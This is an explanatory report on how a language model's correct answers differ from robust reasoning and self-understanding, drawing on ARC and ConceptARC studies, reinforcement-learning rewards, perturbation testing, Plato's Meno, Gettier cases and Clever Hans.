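# Correct Answers, Robust Reasoning and Self-Understanding in Language Models

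## Three questions to ask about a right answer

A language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People use these models to solve mathematical problems, write software and answer medical questions, and they mostly judge a model by whether its answers are right. But a right answer doesn't show whether the reasoning behind it would still work if the problem were changed, or whether the model has any understanding of why it was right.

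A *correct output* is an answer that meets the task's standard (it is true, matches the verified answer, or passes a proof checker), however the system reached it. *Robust reasoning* keeps giving the right answer when irrelevant features of the problem change, and changes its answer when relevant ones do. *Self-understanding* is a system's grasp of how it reached an answer, why that method gives right answers, and where it would fail.

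Correctness is a property of a single answer. Robustness is a property of a method of answering, and no single answer can show it because it depends on what the method would produce on other questions. Self-understanding is the whole system's understanding of its own method.

### How a language model produces text

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for showing non-experts the inside of a model. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, which a stack of layers then refines. The numbers at a given layer and token are called *activations*. Inside each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the numbers at one token draw on those at earlier tokens, but not later ones. This lets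 a model connect "it" with "class" in "The student chose the class because it was easy", an example from *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026). A last step turns the final layer's numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the program picks the next token from that distribution.

One run through the network is a *forward pass*, and it produces one token. To write more, the program appends that token to the text and runs the network again, so a reply of three hundred tokens takes three hundred passes. Each pass uses only the text so far and the model's weights, which are the connection strengths fixed by training.

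When someone asks a model "how did you get that?", the model answers by running a new series of passes over a longer text. Attention gives those passes access to the activations at earlier tokens, so the design does not rule out a genuine report of what happened. But the same passes could just as well produce a plausible explanation from general knowledge of how people solve such problems.

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, developers feed the network human text, often trillions of words, and adjust its weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. That text contains right answers, wrong answers and many explanations of how people reached their answers. In post-training, developers adjust the model further using sample conversations, human rankings of its replies, and rewards for correct answers on tasks a program can check, such as mathematics and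 code.

Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a system trained to predict tokens can do nothing more than predict tokens. This inference ignores the later training and confuses what the system was trained to do with what it now computes. A model may have learned a general procedure for addition or a collection of special-case tricks, and only tests on the trained model can show which.

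Many current models also produce *written reasoning*, or a chain of thought, before they answer. Every token goes back into the input, so models can use this text as scratch paper to solve multi-step problems that no single forward pass can. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates the difference with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives high up until someone grinds it, and stays dry until someone drowns it. A model without written reasoning answers "sugar cube" and then fits every line to sugar, explaining that a white cube looks dark once it is in the coffee. A model with written reasoning considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and settles on the coffee bean.

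The sugar-cube explanation is fluent and complete, but its answer is wrong. The reasoning behind the right answer is also flawed. The model writes that the pencil and the candle "seem to fit well", but gives a reason that counts against them and then drops them.

A reward for right answers does not directly penalise muddle of that sort. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe a training run in which the reward had two parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places in the reply. Nothing scored the reasoning itself. The model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote sixteen attempts at each question, and the training procedure compared each attempt's reward r with the rest of its group:

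advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the sixteen attempts are right and get a reward of 1, the other twelve get 0, and all sixteen have the proper format, so the format reward cancels out. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and training makes the attempts with positive advantages more likely. An attempt that derived the answer correctly gets the same +1.7 as one that reached it because two mistakes happened to cancel.

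The method raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, from 15.6% to 77.9%. It probably favoured sound reasoning too, since mistakes that cancel out on one problem rarely do so on many others. DeepSeek-AI also report that the model began to re-check its steps in writing, although nobody had taught it to. But the method encourages robust reasoning only insofar as it leads to correct outputs, and it encourages self-understanding even less directly, if at all.

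### Two ways to predict a fall, and a third

The properties are easier to tell apart in a much simpler pair of systems. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) imagine two programs that take a number of seconds and return the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP holds a table of past observations and returns the matching entry. EQUATION computes d = 0.5 × g × t², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, which NASA gives as 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On the same imagined test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the questions right and EQUATION gets 76%. LOOK-UP can score higher because its table records real falls, which are affected by air resistance, while the formula leaves air resistance out.

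Suppose we ask both programs how far a heavy steel ball falls in 3 seconds. Air makes little difference to such a ball over a short drop. EQUATION computes 0.5 × 9.8 × 9 = 44.1 metres. If LOOK-UP's entry for 3 seconds is also 44.1 metres, nobody could tell the programs apart by their answers.

The table has entries only for whole seconds, so LOOK-UP has nothing to return for 3.5 seconds. EQUATION can still compute the distance as 0.5 × 9.8 × 12.25 = 60.0 metres.

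A programmer could patch LOOK-UP to take the midpoint between neighbouring entries. The four-second entry would be 78.4 metres, so the patched table would answer 61.25 metres, a bit over a metre too far, because a falling ball covers more ground in the second half of each interval than in the first. Serious sceptics suspect that language models work more like this patched table than the plain one. Millière and Buckner point out that the models are not literal tables, since they produce text that appears nowhere in their training data. The better sceptical claim is that they interpolate, doing well close to examples they have absorbed and badly further away. This can be hard to catch, since an examiner who allowed an error of two metres would pass the patched table at 3.5 seconds, and would detect the flaw only by asking about a time beyond the last entry, where there is no second neighbour.

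EQUATION also has limits. It handles any change in the time, and it correctly gives the same answer if someone paints the ball red. Without air, it would also be right to ignore the object's weight and shape, since a beach ball would fall as fast as an airliner, in NASA's comparison. But in ordinary air, a feather should fall much less far in 3 seconds, because drag opposes the fall. Drag depends on the object's shape and area as well as its speed, as NASA's *falling object with air resistance* explains. EQUATION still returns 44.1 metres. Its reasoning is robust to changes in time but not to changes in drag, and anyone who claims that a system reasons robustly needs to specify which changes the claim covers.

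Chen and colleagues give the two programs to two fictional scientists. Dr Benchmark holds that test performance is at least part of understanding, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode treats performance as indirect evidence of understanding and prefers EQUATION, whose formula captures something about how the data were produced. Chen and colleagues argue that who is right depends on one's account of understanding. But the scientists can settle part of their disagreement without such an account, because both can accept that LOOK-UP produces more correct outputs on this test and that EQUATION reasons more robustly across fall times.

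Neither program has any self-understanding. EQUATION applies a formula but has no representation of doing so. A third program, EXPLAIN, is this report's addition and is not part of Chen and colleagues' paper. It computes the same formula as EQUATION and attaches a note that the figure is half of 9.8 times the square of the time, and that air resistance would make it wrong.

The note is evidence of self-understanding only if it depends on what the program did. A programmer could paste the same note under LOOK-UP's answers, where it would be false. One way to check is to replace the formula inside EXPLAIN with a table and see whether the note changes. If it doesn't, the note never depended on how the program got its answer. If EXPLAIN passes this test, it has a limited form of self-understanding, which covers how it got the answer and one place where it would fail, but not why the formula works.

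We can also give LOOK-UP a truthful note that its figure is a stored measurement and that its table has no entries between whole seconds. It then has a comparable understanding of its own method, even though that method isn't robust at all. So the properties don't form a sequence in which each requires the one before it.

| System and question | Correct output | Robust reasoning | Self-understanding |
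|---|---|---|---|
| LOOK-UP, steel ball, 3 s | yes | no | no |
| EQUATION, steel ball, 3 s | yes | yes, across fall times | no |
| EXPLAIN, steel ball, 3 s | yes | yes, across fall times | in part |
| LOOK-UP with a truthful note, steel ball, 3 s | yes | no | in part |
| EXPLAIN, feather in air, 3 s | no | no, the formula ignores drag | in part |

In the feather case, EXPLAIN gives a wrong answer with an accurate warning about it. A user might well prefer that to a right answer from a program that gives no sign of when to stop trusting it.

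### The road to Larissa

Plato wrote about the gap between being right and understanding in the *Meno*, a dialogue about whether anyone can teach virtue. It dates from about 385 BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato: Meno*. Near the end (in W. R. M. Lamb's 1924 translation), Socrates compares two guides to the city of Larissa. One knows the way, while the other has never been there and doesn't really know it, but has a right opinion about which road to take. Socrates says the second man will be just as good a guide.

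Meno, the young aristocrat Socrates is talking to, objects that the man with knowledge will always succeed and the man with right opinion only sometimes. Socrates replies that a man whose opinion is always right will always be right. Meno then wonders why anyone prizes knowledge more. Socrates compares true opinions to the moving statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which ran away unless their owner tied them down. True opinions are valuable while they stay, but they escape from the soul "until one makes them fast with causal reasoning", when they become knowledge and remain.

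The Greek word translated here as "knowledge" is *epistēmē*, which several scholars think is better translated as "understanding". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) explains that a person can know that it is raining just by looking, without knowing why it rains or when it will stop, whereas *epistēmē* requires a grasp of causes and connections. The chapter *Explanation in the Epistemology of the Meno* also favors "understanding". On that reading, Socrates is distinguishing between having a correct answer and understanding what makes it correct.

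Plato's point is close to robustness but not the same, because the tether keeps an opinion in one person's mind over time, while robustness concerns what happens when the problem changes. Plato doesn't connect the two, but a guide who knows why the road leads to Larissa has a better chance of finding another way when a bridge is down. The passage barely addresses self-understanding, since the causal reasoning is about the road and nothing in the story requires the guide to know how he came by his opinion.

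That omission matters because "understanding why it is correct" can mean two things. It can mean understanding why the answer is true. The steel ball falls 44.1 metres in 3 seconds because its speed rises evenly from zero to 29.4 metres per second, so it averages 14.7 metres per second over the 3 seconds. It can also mean understanding why one's own method got the answer right, and that explanation has to mention the method actually used.

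A physics teacher who remembers "44.1" from last year's exam can give the derivation perfectly, but would still be wrong to say "I worked it out". A student who copied the figure from a table of careful measurements may know exactly why copying it was safe, yet have no idea why balls fall as they do. When a language model writes that the answer is 44.1 metres because distance grows with the square of the time, its explanation of the fall is true, but we still need to find out whether anything inside the model squared the time.

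## What a correct answer establishes, and when it is enough

### Three standards of correctness

Many test questions come with a verified answer, and a program marks a model's reply by comparing it with that answer. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet introduced in 2019, works this way. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver must apply the rule to a new grid. A reply is marked correct only if every cell matches the stored solution. This kind of marking can also reject a correct grid because of its format. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4's score on puzzles of this kind rose from 60.2% to 72.5% when correct grids in the wrong format were accepted.

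A task that asks for a proof may have no stored answer, but a proof checker such as Lean can still check a proof if it and the statement are written in a formal language. The checker tests each step against fixed rules of logic. A proof that passes is correct even if nobody has proved the statement before. But it proves only the formal statement, so a person still has to confirm that this statement expresses the intended claim.

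Most questions people ask language models have no answer key or checker. When someone asks what is causing a rash, an answer is correct if it is true, whether or not anyone can verify it. A doctor can assess the rash, or the patient can wait to see what happens, but either check may be slow, expensive or wrong.

### Ways to be right without good reasoning

None of these standards covers how the system got its answer, and there are several ways to meet them without reasoning well. One is to guess when few answers are plausible. In one puzzle from ConceptARC, a simpler relative of ARC, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 missed the rule that decides where a cyan line should go. Beger and colleagues point out that a rule like o3's would still be right about half the time, because the line could plausibly go only along the top or down the right side.

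Stricter scoring reduces the effect of guessing but doesn't remove it. In *PotARCin*, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026) showed models five pairs of grids at a time and gave credit only if the model correctly judged whether each pair followed the puzzle's rule. On 50 newly written puzzles, a program that always answered "invalid" would have scored 16%, compared with 14% for the model MiniMax M2.5.

A model may also have seen the answer in training. The ConceptARC puzzles have been public since 2023. *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on these puzzles and on 1,600 new ones built around the same concepts. The models averaged 54% on the public puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The researchers can't rule out that the public puzzles were in the training data, but some of the new puzzles may be harder, so memorisation may not explain the whole gap.

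A *shortcut* is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the test data but doesn't make it right. Another ConceptARC puzzle involves finding the bottommost shape in a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude Sonnet 4 instead looked for the colour with the lowest density, meaning the number of visible cells divided by the area of the smallest box around them. This often works because a shape under others has some of its cells hidden. It would fail if the top shape were a thin, hollow frame.

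A correct answer can also come from errors that cancel. Suppose a student works out how far a steel ball falls in 3 seconds, but forgets the half in the formula and misremembers g as 4.9. The student computes 4.9 × 9 = 44.1 metres, which is right. The errors cancel at every fall time, so the student would get the distance right however long the ball fell. A question about the ball's speed would reveal the mistake, because the student would multiply 4.9 by 3 and get half the true figure.

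Edmund Gettier's *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963) describes a related kind of luck. A company's president has told Smith that Jones will get a certain job, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact, Smith himself will get the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't know either of these things. His belief is true and he has good reasons for it, but Gettier argues that he doesn't know it, which challenges the view that knowledge is simply justified true belief.

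Smith's case is closest to errors that cancel. His mistake about who will get the job would normally make his conclusion false, but it is true because he happens to have ten coins in his own pocket. With nine, the same reasoning would have given him a false belief. He isn't guessing, and he isn't using a shortcut either, since the number of coins in a losing candidate's pocket doesn't generally match the number in the winner's.

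### Working back from answers to methods

How much does a right answer tell an examiner about the method behind it? Suppose a model uses either a sound method, which is right 95% of the time, or a shortcut, which is right 70% of the time, and the examiner starts out thinking the two equally likely. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities on evidence, then gives:

odds on the sound method after a right answer = odds before × (0.95 / 0.70)

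The ratio is about 1.36, so one right answer moves the odds from 1:1 to 1.36:1, a probability of 58%. Ten independent right answers multiply the odds by this ratio ten times, bringing them to about 21:1, or 95%.

A wrong answer is much more informative than a right one, because the sound method produces a wrong answer only 5% of the time and the shortcut does so 30% of the time. One wrong answer divides the odds in favor of the sound method by six, which offsets nearly six right answers. After nine right answers and one wrong one, the probability of the sound method is 72%.

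These figures depend on the shortcut doing worse on the test. If it also scores 95%, the ratio is 1, and a thousand right answers don't change the odds. The ratio can also be below 1. LOOK-UP, the table of recorded falls, outscored the physics formula, so a right answer on that test would be slight evidence against the formula.

They also depend on the answers being independent. Each ConceptARC puzzle has three test grids, and the density shortcut would have worked on all three for its puzzle. An examiner who treated three correct grids as independent evidence would give the sound method a probability of 71%, but the evidence supports at most 58%, because a shortcut that passes one of these grids passes them all.

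Exams for people partly avoid this problem, because examiners know the common human misunderstandings and can write questions that people who have them will get wrong. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that the same exams are valid tests of language models only if models misunderstand concepts in the ways people do. Otherwise a model can pass with only an illusion of understanding, which they call "potemkin understanding". For example, it might use a shortcut that no human student would use and that no examiner thought to guard against.

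### The rules behind right answers in ConceptARC

Beger and colleagues looked for such shortcuts. They gave three reasoning models 480 ConceptARC test grids and asked for the finished grid and the rule in words. The models received the puzzles either as text, with a digit for each colour, or as images. The team then sorted the rules into three classes. An intended rule captures the concept the designers had in mind, an unintended rule fits all the examples in some other way, and an incorrect rule doesn't fit them.

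With text input and programming tools, o3 got 75.6% of the grids right, slightly more than the 73% that people got right from images. But o3 gave an unintended or incorrect rule for about 27% of the grids it got right. The figure was also about 27% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4, and about 7% for people, or 9% excluding the many human rules that the team couldn't classify.

One puzzle asks for the middle colour in a row. Claude's rule was to find the digits that appear least often and return the second smallest of them. The rule fit every example and gave the right grid. Much like Smith's belief about the coins, it went from good evidence to a true conclusion through a false premise. The digits are arbitrary labels for colours, so a different numbering could have made the rule fail without changing the puzzle.

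Their results also provide real data for the odds calculation. The first column of numbers below combines their accuracy scores with their rule classifications.

| Model and format | Intended rule, all attempts | Intended rule, when the grid was right | Intended rule, when the grid was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, text | 57% | 73% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, text | 57% | 80% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, text | 46% | 72% | 6% |
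| o3, images | 40% | 70% | 28% |

For o3 on text, a right grid raises the chance that the model stated the intended rule from 57% to 73%, while a wrong grid lowers it to 9%. So here too a wrong answer is more informative than a right one. With images, a wrong grid is weaker evidence that the model missed the rule, because the models often misread the size of a grid or put objects slightly out of place even when they had stated the intended rule. On images, o3 got 29% of grids right but stated the intended rule 40% of the time, so its score understated its ability to find rules.

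These results call for caution. A solver that receives digits can reasonably look for patterns in them, so an unintended rule isn't a mistake in the ordinary sense. Nobody has tested whether people would do the same. The sorting also took judgement, although pairs of annotators agreed on about 85% of a sample. Finally, the rule a model states may not be the one it used. The stated rules matched the grids in over 90% of cases, but that shows only that two parts of the reply agree.

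*Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* (2026) addresses the same question with a model in place of the human readers. A solver model attempted 160 ConceptARC tasks three times each, and a separate judge model scored whether the solver's written reasoning showed that it grasped the concept. In 38% of the 480 evaluations, the solver either gave a right answer with reasoning judged to be flawed or gave a wrong answer despite being judged to understand the concept.

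The 38% covers mismatches in both directions, so it is not a rate of lucky answers. Counting the same way from Beger and colleagues' figures, o3 has a mismatch in about 23% of its attempts on text, and nearly all of these are right grids with the wrong sort of rule. On images the rate is about 28%, and most of these are wrong grids with the intended rule. The size and direction of the mismatch therefore depend a good deal on whether the solver receives the puzzle as text or as an image.

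The judge is a weak point in the two-phase design. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* describes a set of mathematics solutions with correct answers but invalid steps, built to test models that evaluate reasoning. A model that solves the problem itself and compares answers will miss the bad steps. Telling a judge to score only the reasoning may not prevent this, since written reasoning usually leads to an answer. A judge with this weakness would undercount correct answers reached through flawed reasoning.

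Another way to learn about a model's method is to ask for many answers that depend on one rule. Mondorf and colleagues wrote ten test grids for each of their new puzzles. Their best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got at least one grid right on 93% of the puzzles but all ten right on only 23%. It could have had the rule for more than 23% of them, because even a sound method that is right 95% of the time would get ten in a row only 60% of the time. But if the model had a 63% chance of getting each grid right, matching its overall accuracy, and each result were independent, it would have got all ten right on only about 1% of the puzzles. The model probably had a working rule for a fair share of the puzzles, and got some grids right on many others without a rule it could apply consistently.

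An examiner can also ask a model to use a rule in different ways. In *PotARCin*, Beger and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to write a program for the rule, tell valid examples from invalid ones, create a new example, repair a broken one, and work backwards from an output grid to a possible input. The models passed all five tests on 21% to 58% of the public ARC puzzles, 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. On the 50 new puzzles, they passed all five tests on 1% to 8%.

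Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass every test, since a model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. It is more telling that models often wrote a correct program for a rule and then, in a separate conversation, gave an answer that contradicted it. Ranking models by their ordinary scores was also misleading in some cases. Kimi K2.5 got fewer ordinary grids right than MiniMax M2.5 (63% against 73%), yet passed all five tests nearly twice as often. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (Pathak, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that models with very different reasoning abilities can have similar benchmark accuracy.

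### When the answer is all anyone needs

A correct answer is enough when somebody can easily check the output and people will use only the output. In that case, a lucky answer is as useful as a well-reasoned one.

The best case so far is a proof from November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's model Claude to prove the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which includes the Riemann hypothesis as a special case. The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeros of a function that encodes the prime numbers. If it is true, mathematicians can put the tightest possible limit on the error in their estimates of how many primes lie below a given number (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

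Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The next day, the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the code proves the library's statement of the Riemann hypothesis. They announced "full confidence" in the proof, according to Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

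Their checks correspond to four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted the week before. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the stated theorem? Does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel, the part of the program that verifies the steps? A person has to answer the first question, but only has to read the definitions behind one theorem, not all 17 million lines of code.

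So the proof meets the first premise very well. Lean checks that every step is valid, which means that errors can't get through by cancelling out, and that it doesn't matter whether Claude found a step by insight, memory or trial and error. The second premise holds for some people and not for others. Mathematicians have published many theorems that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and people who want to rely on those theorems need to know only that the hypothesis is true. Anyone who wants to learn why it is true needs more, because the checks don't explain the proof.

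The second premise also fails for anyone who wants to predict what Claude will do next. Alpöge guided the model through months of repeated work, so the finished proof is poor evidence of what Claude would produce alone. A reliable checker makes failed attempts harmless by rejecting them, but the successes people see may then be a small part of what the model wrote.

A check has to be reliable as well as easy to run, and how reliable it has to be depends on how often the method is right. Suppose a method is right once in a hundred attempts, and a check passes every right answer and one in a hundred wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones will pass. About half of the answers that pass are wrong, even though the check catches 99% of errors. If the method were right 95% of the time, only about one in 1,900 answers that pass the same check would be wrong. When a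 check is imperfect, users still need to know roughly how often the method is right.

Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* quotes two researchers who disagree about whether results are enough. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, says the aim is to build models that solve important problems and speed up science. He finds it "more interesting and more productive" to talk about what models can do than to discount their successes because of how the models achieve them. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute and a co-author of two of the ConceptARC and ARC studies above, says people want "the right answer for the right reason" because that lets them trust these systems. She wants this both where people can verify answers and where they can't.

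Bubeck's argument is more convincing than Mitchell's when someone has reliably checked the answer. The truth of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't depend on what went on inside Claude. Mitchell's point is stronger for answers that people will use without checking, since trust then has to come from the method or its past results.

Mitchell also accepts that how much the process matters depends on the case, and gives the example of AlphaFold, Google's system for predicting the structures of proteins. Nobody knows exactly which statistical associations it uses, but they seem to work. Even so, the example supports the results-only view less than it appears to. Determining a protein's structure in a laboratory can take months, and predictions are useful in large part because they save that work. A biologist who uses a prediction without checking it is relying on AlphaFold's record with other proteins,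 which is useful only if the new protein is similar enough to them.

Quanta Magazine also quotes Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, who wants a system to "apply an algorithm reliably", whether or not people call that reasoning. This is a more modest demand than Mitchell's, and it would be enough for many users. But a high score doesn't always show that a system meets it. Suppose a hospital tests a model on chest scans, and its staff use a portable scanner for the sickest patients. The model could score well by recognising images from that scanner, then miss the same illness at a hospital that uses one scanner for everyone.

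## What it means for reasoning to be robust

A hospital could test whether its model recognises the illness or only the portable scanner by scanning some sick patients on the ordinary machine and some healthy patients on the portable one. Compared with sick patients scanned on the portable machine, the diagnosis should stay the same for the first group and change for the second. A model that relies on the scanner would get both groups wrong.

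Each of these is a *perturbation*, a deliberate change to a problem to see whether the answer responds as it should. The scans of sick patients test one half of robust reasoning, which we can call *invariance*, and the scans of healthy patients test the other half, *responsiveness*. Both are shares of the changed problems, or variants:

invariance = right answers on variants that keep the original answer / number of such variants

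responsiveness = right answers on variants that have a new answer / number of such variants

### Why one half isn't enough

The steel ball falls 44.1 metres in 3 seconds. Painting it red doesn't affect the answer, but changing the time to 2 seconds makes it 19.6 metres. A program that always prints "44.1 metres" would score 100% for invariance on this problem and 0% for responsiveness.

A test with many different problems would expose that program. But suppose another program had memorised the answer to every original problem and could recognise each problem from its story. It would score 100% for invariance and 0% for responsiveness on the whole test.

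Many researchers nevertheless emphasise invariance. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) describes invariance to surface-level changes as "a critical attribute of robust reasoning". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) adopts a definition based on "stable predictive performance" when inputs vary, which could cover both halves but doesn't separate them. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school mathematics problems that differ only in people's names or number format, such as "$5" and "5 dollars". It counts a "flip" when a model gets the original right and the variant wrong, which the memorising program would never do.

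*WinoPron* (2024), a test of whether systems know whom a pronoun refers to, has one score for staying right when only the pronoun changes and another for changing the answer when the sentence calls for it. For example, "she" is the plumber in "The plumber told the tenant that she had fixed the leak" and the tenant in "The plumber told the tenant that she could move back in". On the first score, a system gets credit for a sentence only if it is right with all four sets of pronouns, and guessing would score 6.25%. On the second, it gets credit only if it is right about both sentences in a pair with the same pronoun, and guessing would score 25%. A system that always picked the person mentioned first would get 50% on the first score, eight times the chance rate, and zero on the second.

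Responsiveness isn't enough by itself either. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other was impossible because of a single changed value or assumption, such as a load beyond the point where the beam collapses. A model that rejected everything would get every impossible problem right. One model came fairly close to this, rejecting 10 of the impossible problems and 14 of the valid ones, each time because the calculation was hard to do by hand.

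Examiners who alter a question also need to check that the right answer has changed. Suppose a test tells a model to swap the digits 6 and 9 in every answer. Then 12 + 4 should give 19, but 12 + 13 still gives 25, so a model that ignored the instruction would get the second sum right. *MatheMagic* (2025) tested models on altered arithmetic that they had to infer from examples. Without any examples, Qwen2.5 72B scored 19.8%, but its score fell to 0.0% once the researchers removed questions whose ordinary answer was still right.

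### Sensitivity and safety

Philosophers have proposed similar conditions for knowledge, partly to deal with lucky true beliefs like Smith's belief about the ten coins. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Safety Condition for Knowledge* describes the two main ones.

*Sensitivity* comes from Robert Nozick (1981), who held that a person knows a proposition P by a method M only if they would not believe P by M if P were false.

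A belief is *safe* if, roughly, the person could not easily have been wrong using the same method. Ernest Sosa (1999) states the condition as "If S were to believe P, P would be true", and means it to hold in every nearby possible world (every similar situation) in which the person believes P by the same method. Duncan Pritchard's slightly more lenient version requires the belief, when formed in the same way, to be true in all very close worlds and in most other nearby ones.

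A belief can be sensitive without being safe. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, Mary reads an unreliable thermometer that happens to show her true temperature, 38°C, and believes it. In the nearest situation where her temperature is different, her son distracts her and she forms no belief about it, so her actual belief is sensitive. But it isn't safe, because in another nearby situation she reads the thermometer and believes a false reading.

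Goldman's fake-barn case (1976) is harder. Henry is driving through a county full of façades that look exactly like barns from the road. He happens to look at the only real barn and believes that there is a barn there. His belief is true and his eyesight is good, but most people intuitively think he doesn't know it. As the case is usually told, the safety condition also implies that he doesn't know, because he could easily have looked at a façade and made the same judgement.

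Whether Henry's belief is sensitive depends on details that seem irrelevant. If a façade would have stood there had there been no barn, he would still have believed he saw a barn, so his belief is insensitive. But if the ground was unsuitable for a façade, he would have seen an empty field, so his belief is sensitive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* also gives an objection from Saul Kripke. If the façades are always green and the real barns are always red, Henry's belief that he sees a red barn is sensitive even when his belief that he sees a barn isn't, although neither seems to be knowledge. Most epistemologists now reject the sensitivity condition, mainly because it has awkward consequences for scepticism.

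Responsiveness resembles sensitivity but is more demanding, since a system has to find the new answer as well as give up the old one. Sensitivity and safety are also both hard to apply to mathematics. Because 42 × 17 = 714 couldn't have been false, there is no situation in which to test for sensitivity, and even a belief based on a coin toss passes Sosa's version of safety. Pritchard therefore requires that the same method also avoid false beliefs in *other* propositions nearby. The coin toss fails this requirement because it could just as easily have led someone to believe that 32 ÷ 0.67 = 40. Perturbation tests work in much the same way, since an examiner can ask for 43 × 17 to check the method used for 42 × 17.

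Safety also depends on where someone uses a method. Henry's eyesight would give him knowledge in a county without façades. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (Vandenburgh, 2023) describes a model that detects Covid but mistakes SARS for it. This hardly matters where SARS is rare. In a hospital with many SARS patients, all of the model's Covid diagnoses are unsafe, including the correct ones, because the patient could easily have had SARS instead.

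An error can also be close without being likely, if only a small change would bring it about. *The Epistemic Risk of Risk* (2026) credits Pritchard with this distinction between closeness and probability. For example, a model might fail on a wording that is one word away from the usual one but that only one user in ten thousand would type, so the failure barely affects its accuracy.

### Clever Hans

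Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany who appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes a test in which he and the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, each whispered a number in Hans's ear. Neither man knew the other's number, so only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When they repeated each test with both men knowing the answer, he got 29 of 31 right.

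Hans was reading the questioner's body. People bent forward slightly after asking a question and, without meaning to, jerked their heads up when he reached the right number of taps. Anyone who knew these signs could make them on purpose and control his answers.

Pfungst also fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of answers right when he could still see the questioner, but only 2 of 35 when he couldn't. He strained to look around the blinders, and they may have upset him, but he wore them in both cases, so discomfort doesn't explain his failures.

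Hans would have passed many perturbation tests. He could answer different questioners, and did just as well when Pfungst didn't think the question to himself. If the sum changed from 8 to 9, a questioner who knew the new answer would jerk his head one tap later, and Hans would tap 9. So his answers were sensitive under ordinary conditions, and fairly safe as long as the questioner knew the answer and stood in view.

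The horse Clever Hans failed when Pfungst separated the cue from the answer. A perturbation test can detect a shortcut only if some of its variants also separate the cue from the answer. Vandenburgh gives the example of a model that recognises gulls by the water behind them. Showing it gulls on many different lakes would not expose the shortcut, but showing it a warbler on the same water would.

### What an average hides

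Suppose an examiner writes five variants of each of 100 problems, and two models each get 90% of the 500 questions right. Model A gets every variant of 90 problems right and every variant of the other ten wrong. Model B misses one variant of each of 50 problems and gets everything else right.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 500 | 450 | 450 |
| Problems right in all five variants | 90 | 50 |
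| Problems right in at least one variant | 90 | 100 |
| Problems right by majority vote over the five | 90 | 100 |
| Chance that a right answer to one variant means all five are right | 100% | 56% |

The average doesn't show how the errors are distributed. If Model A solves a problem in one wording, it will solve it in all five, whereas Model B has only a 56% chance of doing so (0.50 / 0.90). Model B is even less consistent than a model whose errors fell at random, which would get all five right on about 59% of problems (0.9⁵) rather than 50%.

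But Model B can solve all 100 problems. A user who asked each question in all five wordings and took the most common answer would always be right, whereas rewording wouldn't help with the ten problems that Model A can't solve. Someone who can ask only once, and can't check the answer, may still prefer Model A if it's possible to learn which problems it fails.

Current models look more like Model B on easy questions. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave models 136 groups of four closely related prompts and ran each prompt six times. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they got all four prompts in a group right, four times each, at an estimated rate of 80.5% to 92.4%. Among the top 12 models, most groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts.

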